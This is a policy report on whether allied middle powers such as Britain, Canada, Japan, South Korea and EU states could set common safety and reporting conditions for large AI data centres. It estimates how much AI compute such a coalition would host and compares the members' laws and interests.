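# Common conditions for AI data centres among allied host countries, and their place in international compute governance

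## Host countries, hosting conditions and compute governance

A host country is the country where a data centre is located, whoever owns it. Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and several European countries host, or want to host, large artificial intelligence (AI) data centres owned by foreign, mostly American, companies. These hosts are middle powers, meaning countries other than the United States and China that have real economic and diplomatic influence. Each can set hosting conditions, which are requirements that a data centre must meet to get building permission, a grid connection or government support, or to keep running. Such conditions are one form of compute governance, meaning rules that govern AI through the chips and data centres it needs.

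### AI data centres, their owners and their tenants

AI compute means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, together with the data centres that power and cool them. According to *Energy demand from AI*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), servers, the computers that hold the chips, take about 60% of the electricity in a modern data centre on average. Storage takes around 5% and networking equipment up to 5%. Cooling takes from 7% in an efficient large site to more than 30% in an inefficient one, and batteries and generators provide backup during power cuts. AI sites differ from older ones chiefly in power density. By 2027, a single rack of advanced servers, which is the size of a large refrigerator, could have the same peak power demand as 65 households, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

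Because the chips need so much electricity, the industry usually states a data centre's size as the maximum power it can draw, in megawatts (MW). A megawatt is a million watts, and a thousand megawatts make a gigawatt, the output of a typical nuclear power plant. Traditional data centres draw 10 to 25 MW, while large AI centres can exceed 100 MW, which the IEA equates to the consumption of 100,000 households. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, reports that OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on a little over 200 MW in December 2025. At that ratio, a 100 MW site would hold about 50,000 chips of that generation.

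The company that trains a model often does not own the chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These five are hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centres in many countries. They use some of their chips and rent others to customers including OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the highest capability reached so far). Both developers own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

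A site may also have a landlord. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for the British parliament, describes "co-location" sites, where one company runs the building and rents out space in it. Responsibility for one site may therefore be split among the landlord, the owner of the chips and the developer that uses them. The landlord knows how much power the building draws, but perhaps only the developer knows what the chips are computing. A government that wants both facts has to decide which company must supply each.

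### Training a model and running it

During training, chips process very large amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the numbers inside a model to improve its outputs. These numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive the size of a pocket notebook.

The size of a training run is the number of operations it uses. An operation (often "FLOP", for floating-point operation) is one arithmetic step by a chip, such as multiplying two numbers. Regulators often use a threshold of 10^26 operations. If all eight billion people on Earth did one sum a second without rest, they would take about 400 million years to do that many. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, took about a fifth of that threshold, based on the figure in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for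 AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024).

Running a finished model to answer users' requests is called inference. A single copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, but a popular service needs thousands, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which set out the general case for compute governance. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute for inference and half for research and development. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

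If other developers divide their compute as OpenAI does, a rule that covers only very large training runs will apply to a minority of the work done by a host country's chips. A site that only runs inference still holds the weights of the models it runs, so a thief could steal them there as well as at the training site.

### Why governments regulate AI through its chips

AI development needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Anyone can copy a published data set or algorithm at almost no cost, and officials cannot reliably measure talent. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why chips are easier to govern. Large AI sites are detectable because they fill industrial buildings, draw enormous power and go through planning offices. Access to chips is excludable because whoever holds a chip can cut a user off, if necessary by unplugging it. Compute is quantifiable because inspectors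 can count chips and look up what each can do. Finally, very few companies make the most advanced chips or the tools for making them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues name three such companies: ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines; TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer; and Nvidia, the American designer.

A host country gets only part of this leverage. It can find the site, count the chips and, as a last resort, switch them off by cutting the grid connection. Control over who gets chips lies mostly with other countries, above all the United States, which requires export licences for advanced chips. A host that is home to a key supplier, as the Netherlands is to ASML, also has influence through that industry, but it would have this influence even if it hosted no data centres.

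Sastry and colleagues concede that a satellite image may show a data centre without showing which models it holds. To learn that, a government needs the operator to monitor and report how customers use its machines, which raises questions of privacy and commercial secrecy. A developer might one day spread a training run over many smaller sites, and some dangerous specialised models need little compute. Better algorithms also reduce the compute a given capability requires. Sastry and colleagues therefore present compute governance as a complement to other AI rules, well suited only to industrial-scale development.

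### What a host can require, and the risk of acting alone

A host government's strongest leverage comes from a company's physical presence in the country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues observe that a company that has invested capital in a country is easier to regulate, inspect and negotiate with than one that serves its customers from another continent. The host can tax it, insist on local partners, or require certain data to stay in the country. However, the host does not automatically control the models on the site, and a model running there soon falls behind if its foreign developer stops supplying updates. The host's leverage also weakens over time, because around 80% of the capital cost of a current data centre is computing equipment, which owners replace every three to six years and could replace with new equipment elsewhere.

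Britain is pursuing both voluntary and compulsory conditions for data centres. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), published in October, sets out tests under five headings: electricity bills, local communities, the environment, jobs and national security. The government encourages all data centres to meet them, but "strategic" ones must do so to qualify for extra government help. Clark and colleagues report that this help includes quicker access to the grid, and that some sites of exceptional importance may run their own generators while they wait. A cyber security bill would require organisations within its scope to report cyber incidents within 24 hours and send a full report within 72 hours, according to *Data Centre Investment in the UK* (2026), a note by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner. The government has proposed specific reporting thresholds for data centres.

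A government that sets stricter conditions than its neighbours may lose data centre projects to them. Suppose a developer is choosing between countries A and B for a 100 MW site. Both have the same electricity prices, taxes and waiting times, but only A sets safety and reporting conditions. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American site of this size is worth about $10 billion over its life, and that a three-month delay would reduce that value by $178 million. If the two countries resemble the American case, and if A's conditions add one month to approval, they cost the developer about $60 million. This is only 0.6% of the site's value, but it is enough to send the project to B when everything else is equal.

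If A's conditions cause no delay, the difference is only the cost of some staff and paperwork, which a slightly better plot of land might outweigh. But A's ministers cannot see the developer's accounts, and the developer gains by exaggerating the burden, so the ministers may well waive the conditions to be safe. B's government might have liked to set similar conditions, but may well decide against it for the same reasons.

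If both countries set the same conditions, the $60 million cost applies in either place, and the developer goes back to comparing land and power. Neither government can win the site by offering laxer rules, as long as both keep to the agreement. The remaining danger is that the developer builds in a third country, C, that stays outside the agreement. The movement of AI compute to such countries because of the coalition's conditions is called leakage. How much leakage would occur is an empirical question that cannot be answered from this example.

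Governments compete for these projects. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from Brookings, another American think tank, describes EU member states as still competing over where compute will go and who will get the jobs. Some developers are reportedly turning from Germany to Belgium because of the backlog in German grid connections, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. This is evidence that delays affect where developers build, but it is little evidence that a duty to report incidents would. Belfield, who was also a main author on the 2024 paper on compute governance, expects states to want assurance that others are not undercutting them. He adds that companies also have a reason to favour common rules, since they would rather not supply slightly different information to a dozen governments.

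### Two questions and a set of example conditions

Can allied host countries set the same safety and reporting conditions for large AI data centres, so that no company can play one country off against another? And could those conditions form part of a wider international agreement on AI compute? An agreement among hosts might achieve the first aim but contribute little to the second, because most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, outside any coalition of middle powers. Belfield sketches how national rules could lead to a global system, with an international agency harmonising and monitoring them, but he starts from rules in the largest AI powers as well as their allies.

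Answering the first question requires counting the AI compute that the prospective members host or will host soon, since a coalition with very little of it has little to bargain with. The next steps are to compare what each government wants from its data centres and to draft conditions that all of them could apply. Analysts can then estimate the leakage the draft would cause, and the governments can look for benefits that would make joining better than staying out. They also need a forum to negotiate in. Before signing, they have to check the draft against their trade agreements and make it compatible with US export licences for chips.

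The answer to the second question depends on what the members do with the conditions once they are in force. They would have to decide whether to accept one another's inspections, and whether to pool company reports into an international register of large training runs, listing who ran each one, where, and with how much compute. The last task is to find out whether such inspections and records would fit proposed international agreements.

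It is hard to judge any of this without a text to test, so a single set of example conditions serves throughout. It is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. It covers sites with more than 100 MW of AI capacity, where the companies responsible would have to:

1. register the site, its owner and the number of chips;
2. report training runs above 10^26 operations;
3. protect model weights to an agreed standard;
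4. report serious incidents within 72 hours;
5. admit one inspection a year.

An American cloud company might own a 150 MW site in Canada and rent it to a frontier developer. The site and its chips would go on a register before any training began. If the developer used 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model there, the Canadian authorities would receive a report of the run, but the conditions would not let them forbid it. If the site only ran models that the developer had trained in Texas, there would be no training run to report, but the other four conditions would still apply. An 80 MW site next door would be exempt from all five.

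## Counting the AI compute a coalition would host

Analysts can count the AI compute in a group of countries by where the chips are, who owns them, or how much power the data centres can draw. Some counts also include projects that have only been announced. Google's chips in a data centre in Finland would count as Finnish by location and American by ownership. Hosting conditions apply to data centres on a country's territory, so a coalition first needs to know where the chips are.

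### The 2025 count of GPU clusters

One common starting point is a count of GPU clusters, which are groups of linked AI chips (most commonly graphics processing units, or GPUs). Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance and China had 15%. A Carnegie study by Phillips-Robins and colleagues uses this count and gives China 14% and the EU less than 5%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's dataset, describes the roles of Britain, Germany and Japan as marginal, although all three were traditionally strong in supercomputing.

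The researchers recorded each cluster's owner, location, chips and power capacity, and rated how likely each planned cluster was to be built. When a source gave only the power capacity, they estimated the number of chips from it. Some announcements gave inconsistent figures. For example, Sesterce, a cloud company, said it would build two sites in eastern France with 600 MW and 500,000 chips by 2028. That is too little power for 500,000 current Nvidia chips, so Epoch AI kept the power figure and entered 300,000 chips.

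Pilz, Rahman and colleagues estimate in *GPU Clusters* that their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's cluster performance as of March 2025. They believe the distribution is still broadly representative, but warn that companies and sectors report unevenly. They also anonymise the Chinese systems and round their specifications. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds when they used the data.

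The count is good evidence that the United States is far ahead, even though its coverage is thin. It is poor evidence about any one middle power, because a single unreported site could double a small country's share.

### Newer figures from customs records

In October 2026, Epoch AI published estimates that depend less on what companies choose to announce. They draw on customs records, which are useful because manufacturers package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and then ship them abroad. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries combined.

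The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same estimates. All other countries, including China, had the remaining 22%, compared with 28% over the whole period.

The 18% is an upper limit on the share a coalition of allied hosts would have, because it also includes the Gulf states, India, Malaysia and every other country with AI chips. Customs records can also give the wrong destination. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

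### Ownership, power and announcements

Middle powers control little of the hardware when it is counted by owner. The five American hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the total to Google alone. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish the country where a firm is headquartered from the country where the activity takes place, and stress that neither connection alone gives a government control.

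Power capacity is easier to observe, but the figure must cover AI sites only. A country's total for all data centres includes those that handle email, banking and video, so comparing it with a world total for AI would exaggerate the country's share. Epoch AI maintains a separate database of large AI sites and estimates the AI capacity of each from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. The database now has 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, meaning the power available to the computing equipment. With cooling and other overheads, the same sites need 20.4 GW. A government that sets a threshold of 100 MW has to specify which kind of power it means, since a site with 100 MW of IT power may need 120 to 150 MW in total.

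This database's coverage is improving quickly. In July 2026 it listed just over 60 sites, running or under construction, equivalent to roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). By September it had 86 sites and an estimated 44% (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*). But it concentrates on the largest sites, most of which are American, so it will miss much of the capacity of countries with many smaller sites.

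Power is also an imperfect measure of computing performance. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 11.5% measured in gigawatts but about 5% measured by performance, because Chinese chips are less efficient. The distortion is small when comparing Europe with the United States, because both use the same hardware.

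Announced projects are the least reliable measure. For example, Epoch AI's cluster data lists the 3 GW project in South Korea as "likely" and planned for 2028, but the source for that entry describes what the site would be if its backers completed it as envisioned.

### Operating and planned capacity by country

Europe 2031 compiles a database of AI data centres of 10 MW or more in Europe, including Britain and Norway, and notes that no complete public list exists. It forecasts around 2 GW of AI data centre capacity in Europe by the end of 2026, mostly in the Nordic countries, and almost 21 GW by 2031. The 2031 figure covers existing and announced sites and assumes that developers will build most of what they have announced. Outside Europe, the forecast lists only the largest announcements.

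The table below draws mainly on this source. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major AI site in South Korea or Australia that was publicly known to be operating in June 2026. The European sources do not separate sites under construction from announced ones, so the table combines them in one column. A dash means the figure is missing, not zero.

| Host | Operating AI capacity, late 2026 | Under construction or announced | Official or proposed target |
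|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Under 1 GW, together with France and Germany | No more than about 2 GW in total by 2031, including a site above 500 MW | 6 GW by 2030 |
| France | See Britain | About 7.8 GW in total by 2031 | Part of a proposed 15% European share by 2030 |
| Germany | See Britain | About 1.9 GW in total by 2031 | Part of the proposed European share |
| Nordic countries | More than 1 GW | About 1.9 GW in total by 2031 in Norway alone | Part of the proposed European share |
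| Canada | – | 3.6 GW in two projects | – |
| Japan | Marginal share in 2025 | Sites of several hundred MW | – |
| South Korea | No major known site | 4 GW in two projects | – |
| Australia | No major known site | At least one gigawatt-scale project | – |

The British target of 6 GW is for "AI-capable" capacity, which could include buildings that are suitable for AI chips but hold other equipment. Even so, Britain looks far from meeting it. Europe 2031 forecasts that France, Norway and Germany will have the most AI compute in Europe by 2031, with Germany at 9% of the total, or about 1.9 GW. Britain ranks below them, so its known projects amount to at most about a third of the target.

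The EU's special envoy for industrial AI suggested in November 2026 that Europe should have 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030. Europe 2031 also explores a 15% share, but for 2031 and only as a hopeful alternative to its main forecast.

### The coalition's share today and in 2030

Suppose the coalition consists of Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and all of Europe, which is generous because some European countries might not join. Europe 2031 puts the world's AI data centre capacity at about 30 GW at the beginning of 2026 and Europe's share at roughly 5%, or 1.5 GW. Canada and Japan would add some capacity, and South Korea and Australia very little. The coalition's share is therefore at least 5% and, going by Epoch AI's customs estimates, well below 18%.

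Europe's share of the world's AI compute may already be shrinking. Europe 2031 estimates that the world total is growing about 2.2-fold a year, which would take it to 66 GW by the end of 2026. Europe's expected 2 GW would then be 3% of that total.

For 2030, the calculation can use the forecast's figures for 2031 if "by 2031" means the end of the previous year. The world total is then about 370 GW. If developers build every announced project, Europe has 21 GW, South Korea 4 GW and Canada 3.6 GW:

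(21 + 4 + 3.6) / 370 = 28.6 / 370 ≈ 7.7%

If they build only half, the 2 GW that Europe already has remains, and half of the other 26.6 GW is added to it:

(2 + 13.3) / 370 = 15.3 / 370 ≈ 4.1%

The world total stays the same in both cases because chip production limits it, and chips that do not go to Europe or Canada will go elsewhere. The sum excludes Japan and Australia, but each extra 4 GW there would add only about one percentage point. Europe 2031 builds on an earlier forecast by the AI Futures Project that had a world total of 435 GW by 2030. With that total, the two results fall to 6.6% and 3.5%.

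The coalition's share would stay below 10% even if every known project succeeded. To reach 15% of 370 GW, Europe would need about 55 GW, more than two and a half times what developers have announced. France accounts for over a quarter of the 28.6 GW, and without it the share in the optimistic case falls from 7.7% to 5.6%.

All these figures overstate what the example conditions would cover, because they include European sites as small as 10 MW, while the conditions apply only above 100 MW. The first condition, a register of sites, owners and chip counts, would give members better figures than any outside researcher can obtain.

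### Whether a single-digit share gives leverage

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a country or bloc with a meaningful share of AI infrastructure could gain something like the power of OPEC, whose oil-exporting members coordinate their production. Even a single-digit share, they write, would probably be enough "to inflict real costs" if the hosts could credibly take it offline. They offer no calculation, but some of their other figures can be used to make a rough one.

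A 100 MW site with recent Nvidia chips is estimated to earn nearly $200 million a month when it starts running at full capacity. At that rate, switching off Europe's 1.5 GW would cost up to $3 billion a month in lost revenue. That loss would matter, but it is small compared with the some $670 billion that the largest American technology companies are spending on compute in 2026, or about $56 billion a month.

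The effect on the world's supply would also be brief at today's pace of construction. If capacity grows from 30 GW to 66 GW during 2026, the world adds 3 GW a month, so losing 1.5 GW would set global capacity back by about two weeks. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has also been growing quickly, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

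The same share would matter more if the market were growing more slowly. Europe 2031 forecasts that annual growth will fall to about 1.25-fold by 2031. The world would then be adding around 6 GW a month, so losing the coalition's 28.6 GW would set global capacity back by between four and five months.

#### What the hosted chips do

The threat would be stronger if frontier developers trained their best models in coalition countries, but at present they probably do little of this. The five largest AI data centres in Epoch AI's database are all in the United States and range from 636 MW to 1,246 MW. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think a 100 MW site is no longer large enough for frontier training. They also judge that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI sites combined have less computing power than the site Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana.

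New sites may not change this. A 1 GW campus planned in France, with the French developer Mistral listed as its user, would be close to the size of New Carlisle today. However, the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. If this continues, the largest site will have about 5 GW by mid-2028, when the French campus is due to open.

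The chips in coalition countries therefore probably do other work, such as inference and smaller training runs. Epoch AI also estimated in 2026 that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading frontier developers. Hosted chips do not necessarily serve local users, since customers in other countries can rent many of them remotely.

#### How quickly work could move

An operator can move inference quickly by copying a model's weights to another site with free chips and redirecting users' requests there. A developer can also move a training run by copying the partly trained model, but only to a site with a large enough cluster available. Differences in cost would seldom prevent either move. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank study of 85 countries, calculates that the cost of producing compute varies by only 12–20% between them, because hardware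 makes up most of the cost and sells at a world price.

Some computing work cannot move abroad, for example when the law requires a hospital's or a ministry's data to stay in the country. But shutting down the data centres that do this work would hurt the host's own hospitals and ministries more than the American cloud company. OPEC's members do not face quite the same problem, since they sell much of their oil abroad and can pump later any oil they leave in the ground now. Computing time lost while a chip sits idle cannot be recovered, and the chip continues to lose value.

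In Lokshin's model, stable regulation and trust matter more than cheap electricity in deciding which countries can export compute. This suggests that a coalition would also harm itself by threatening to switch off every data centre on its territory, because the threat alone would damage the trust that brings in foreign customers.

#### Whether scarce power helps the hosts

A shortage of electricity makes a running site harder to replace. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report waits for a grid connection of 5–7 years in Britain, up to 7 in Germany and more than 5 in the Kanto region around Tokyo. In the United States the wait is usually 1–3 years, but it can reach 7 in northern Virginia. Developers can shorten the wait by generating power on site, usually from gas, though obtaining the equipment still takes 1–2 years. An owner that lost a connected site in Europe could ship the chips to America,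 but would earn nothing from them until they had power.

Scarcity thus raises the value of the sites a coalition already has. It also makes announced sites less likely to open on time, so the result for half-built projects deserves as much attention as the higher one. If connection queues in Germany last seven years, the country has a few valuable connections to bargain with but little prospect of many more by 2030.

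The leverage is most credible against a single site that breaks the rules. If the owner of a 150 MW data centre refused an inspection, disconnecting the site would cost up to $300 million a month in revenue, far more than admitting the inspectors. The host would lose one site's services, and every other operator could avoid disconnection by complying.

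## Comparing what the prospective members want

A coalition can disconnect a site for breaking a common rule only if its members have already agreed on the rule. No government has taken a position on the example conditions, so anyone planning the coalition has to infer each member's likely response from what its government wants from hosted compute, how much it depends on the United States, what AI law it already has, and which of its own firms the conditions would help or hurt.

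### Aims, dependence and domestic firms

All the prospective members rely on American chips, cloud services and models. In June 2026, a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its leading models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brookings reports that Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the US government lifted the controls. The episode gave allied governments a reason to want more control over AI, but it also showed that Washington could cut off their access to technology they rely on.

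Britain wants both investment in AI and influence over it. In September 2025 it signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States to attract AI investment. *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy*, a paper by Maddox, O'Sullivan and Jenkins (2026) for the British think tank Chatham House, describes the deal as "essentially frozen" because Washington objects to Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules. They also consider military and intelligence ties with the United States indispensable for now. After seeing one technology deal stall over regulation, ministers may be wary of adding more rules. British firms that audit and secure computer systems could gain work from common conditions, while companies that build or let data centres would bear some of the cost.

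Canada could be an attractive host, and its relations with Washington have worsened. In the essay *The Moonshot* (2026), Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, examines what it would take for middle powers to build their own frontier AI. He names Canada, Australia and the EU as the most likely partners, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, given their ties to the United States and need for security guarantees.

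Japan is putting much of its effort into AI for factories and robots. Noetra, a venture selected by a Japanese government agency and funded by 44 companies and organisations, is developing models for manufacturing, logistics and health care. Brookings points out that its planned cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips will remain exposed to US jurisdiction. However, the cluster may be too small for the example conditions to cover. It would need about 55 MW if each chip used roughly 2 kilowatts, as at OpenAI's Abilene site. Rubin chips may use more power, but the cluster would exceed 100 MW only if they needed over 3.6 kilowatts each. The conditions could therefore cover larger sites that foreign companies build in Japan but not apply to the country's flagship project.

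South Korea also supports domestic developers through a programme in which groups of companies compete for public funding. Its science ministry counts eight notable Korean models in 2025, against 59 American and 35 Chinese ones. Korean companies lead in the memory chips that AI processors need, and they can sell these to data centres anywhere. Conditions on Korean sites would probably do them little harm, and much less than a dispute with Washington would.

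The EU institutions want Europe to depend less on foreign technology. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, with up to €10 billion of public money, about half of it from the EU. The Commission could attach hosting conditions to this funding. France wants Mistral to be a strong national developer, though the company relies on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft as a financier and customer. Mistral also sells computing capacity, so the common conditions would apply to any site it runs above 100 MW. Germany is strong in engineering and industrial data, and its manufacturers would notice the conditions mainly if the conditions raised the price of computing.

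The Nordic hosts mostly offer electricity and space. Leicht lists Scandinavian renewables and Finnish nuclear power among the sources that could bring data centres online quickly. Nordic landlords and power producers would suffer first if conditions drove foreign customers away, so these governments have a strong interest in their competitors adopting the same rules.

### A study of twenty jurisdictions

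The best comparison of these countries' AI laws is *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). It covers rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions. These include Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France and Germany, but no Nordic country.

Schwab and colleagues chose jurisdictions that are important as markets or rule-makers but host no frontier developer. By their test, a country hosts one if a company headquartered there has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Mistral and Canada's Cohere were both below that threshold on 30 July 2026. They also sought a spread of regions and took account of the languages they could read. They scored each jurisdiction on factors including economic weight, computing resources and diplomacy,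 and the scores ranged from 3.42 out of 10 for Kenya to 8.15 for France. This range shows that the sample is varied, but not that it is representative.

None of the six countries had a domestic developer that would have had to report a training run under the second example condition. For now, the reporting duty would fall on foreign companies, most of them American.

The researchers searched laws, official guidance, national strategies and bills. They counted an instrument if it defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or if it addressed risks specific to such models. They left out voluntary industry commitments, court rulings and anything on defence or national security. They found 101 instruments with 382 provisions in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses, and reporting serious incidents. When they completed a search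 and found nothing in an area, they recorded the absence as a finding.

Most of the jurisdictions address the same subjects, but few do so with binding law. Only 85 of the provisions (22%) are binding, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of those. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions, including Japan, France and Germany, have no binding provisions of their own, although EU law applies in the last two. Eleven have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models that companies choose to submit and has no statutory mandate.

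Some of the EU's lead arises because the researchers based their categories partly on EU law. They also used a language model to help extract about four-fifths of the records, though a researcher checked each one against the original text. The table shows their findings on the matters closest to the second and fourth example conditions.

| Member | Binding duties on developers of large models | Compute threshold | Duty to report serious AI incidents |
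|---|---|---|---|
| EU, including France and Germany | Assess risks and test models | 10^25 operations | Developers report to the AI Office |
| South Korea | Assess and manage risks | 10^26 operations, plus two other tests | Voluntary guidance for financial companies |
| Britain | None | None | Non-binding guidance on having reporting procedures |
| Canada | None | None | None |
| Japan | None, though official guidance carries weight | None | Guidance for public bodies and their suppliers |

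EU law also applies in Sweden, Finland and Denmark. Norway is outside the EU but adopts much of its single-market law.

### Where the conditions would need new law

The EU already has much of the law it needs to require reports on training. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, and Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission. However, this duty depends on whether the model is offered in the EU, not on where it was trained. A developer could train a model in Sweden, sell it only outside the EU, and not have to notify the Commission. A hosting condition would cover such cases.

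South Korea's threshold matches the example condition, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU's rules but not South Korea's. South Korea's law also applies only to models that are state of the art and meet a test of severity. Britain, Canada and Japan would need a new rule whatever the size of the training run.

Incident reporting rules follow a similar pattern. The AI Act requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" or face fines, but it sets no deadline in hours. South Korea was consulting on a draft notice for operators of high-performance AI when Schwab and colleagues published their study in August 2026. Britain's planned cyber security law would set a 72-hour deadline for reporting cyber incidents, but that duty is designed for break-ins and outages and may not apply when a model causes serious harm without either.

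The other three conditions lie outside the study's four areas. Article 55 of the AI Act gives the EU a basis for protecting weights by requiring developers of the largest models to secure the model and its physical infrastructure. Other countries may have relevant rules in national-security law, which the researchers excluded. The AI Office can demand information from developers and evaluate their models, but this is different from entering a data centre to count chips.

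Japan might not need legislation. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". A June 2026 guideline also requires companies to test generative AI before selling it to the government. An American cloud company with Japanese public contracts would have good reason to follow similar guidance on data centres.

In Canada, by contrast, an expert did not expect a general AI law, because the government prioritises commercialising AI. The expert also said that the voluntary code has little weight because the major frontier developers have not signed it. Leicht counts the EU among the likeliest partners, and it already has much of the necessary law, but willingness and suitable law do not always go together. Canada seems politically willing but has little law to build on, while South Korea has a binding AI law but strong reasons not to upset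 Washington.

### Signs of willingness and division

In April 2026 Liz Kendall, technology secretary in Keir Starmer's government, said that Britain would work with other middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada on AI security. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that she also promised to publish best practice on evaluating AI models, and said the work should not be seen as weakening Britain's relationship with the United States. Her statement is good evidence that Britain is willing to share technical knowledge, but it does not address the regulation of data centres.

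Andy Burnham has since replaced Starmer as prime minister. Maddox and colleagues advise the new government to form "coalitions of the willing" on separate subjects, including AI governance, and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to do so. The government has not necessarily accepted this advice. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, has also called for coalitions that form issue by issue. Common hosting conditions suit this approach because the members would have to agree about data centres but could still disagree about trade or defence.

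France has been harder to align with the others. It initially opposed EU membership of Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain group, before the EU joined in June 2026. Japan and South Korea had already joined, which Brookings takes as evidence that middle powers still align with Washington by default when they have no framework of their own. France also has a data-centre venture with the United Arab Emirates, so it has to consider a partner outside the coalition when it decides how strictly to treat such sites.

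These disputes concern how closely to work with Washington and whose money to accept. None of them shows that any government objects to knowing who owns a data centre or how many chips it holds.

### Leicht's case against joint regulation

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that middle powers cannot steer AI development in the United States and are worse off for trying. The EU was able to influence foreign companies through its data protection law because officials built it up quietly, before data protection became politically important. AI is already a major political issue, and the US administration closely watches who regulates US companies. If a European rule became a real burden, a developer could ask Washington to help it avoid the rule. Leicht praises the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but doubts that it adds enough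 to California's transparency law to justify the effort.

Leicht also objects that a middle power has limited leverage over the United States, and if it uses this to regulate frontier AI for the world's benefit, it has less left for its own needs. Leicht considers access to the best models more urgent. *Beware the Permanent Periphery* advises middle powers to offer sites, electricity, funding or political tolerance for American-owned data centres in exchange for guaranteed access. Washington would find it hard to break such a deal, because it would then lose compute that American companies had already paid for. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) similarly argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

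The same essay on the periphery warns against protecting domestic AI companies and describes government purchasing rules in Europe and East Asia that already favour them. Schwab and colleagues found no such preference in their 101 instruments, but they were studying risk rules and would not have counted an industrial subsidy.

*The Moonshot* considers the opposite strategy, in which a coalition builds a frontier model itself. Leicht puts the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years. The project would need about three million chips and 5–6 GW of power, which is two and a half to three times the AI capacity expected in all of Europe at the end of 2026. Leicht invites readers to take this either as a plan or as proof that the idea is unrealistic. Even if the coalition had the money, Washington could break it up by offering one member large data-centre investments and relief from export controls.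 To prevent this, Leicht proposes that members commit most of their contributions irrevocably.

### The replies, and what they mean for hosting conditions

Replying in *The Future's Not Set*, the Substack writer guywj accepts much of this and proposes a cheaper first step. Middle powers would pool the parts of the AI supply chain they control and bargain together for access to American models. The pool could include Dutch chip-printing machines, Korean memory, Japanese chip-making equipment, and Canadian and Norwegian energy. guywj concedes that ASML's monopoly has given the Netherlands almost no leverage on its own, because the United States can retaliate through security, finance and trade. A coalition would have more ways to withstand such retaliation. It might still collapse if members made separate deals, but they would learn this without spending $500 billion.

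Brookings also favours joint action but rejects this use of the supply chain, because threats would invite the confrontation that middle powers need to avoid. It prefers shared computing projects and public purchasing that give members more choice of supplier. *The Compute Coalition*, the Carnegie study used earlier for site costs, proposes a different partnership. A summary by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) states that not even the United States can build the world's AI infrastructure alone and calls for a broader coalition of democracies. Supporters of joint action thus disagree about whether to pressure the United States, reduce dependence on it or include it.

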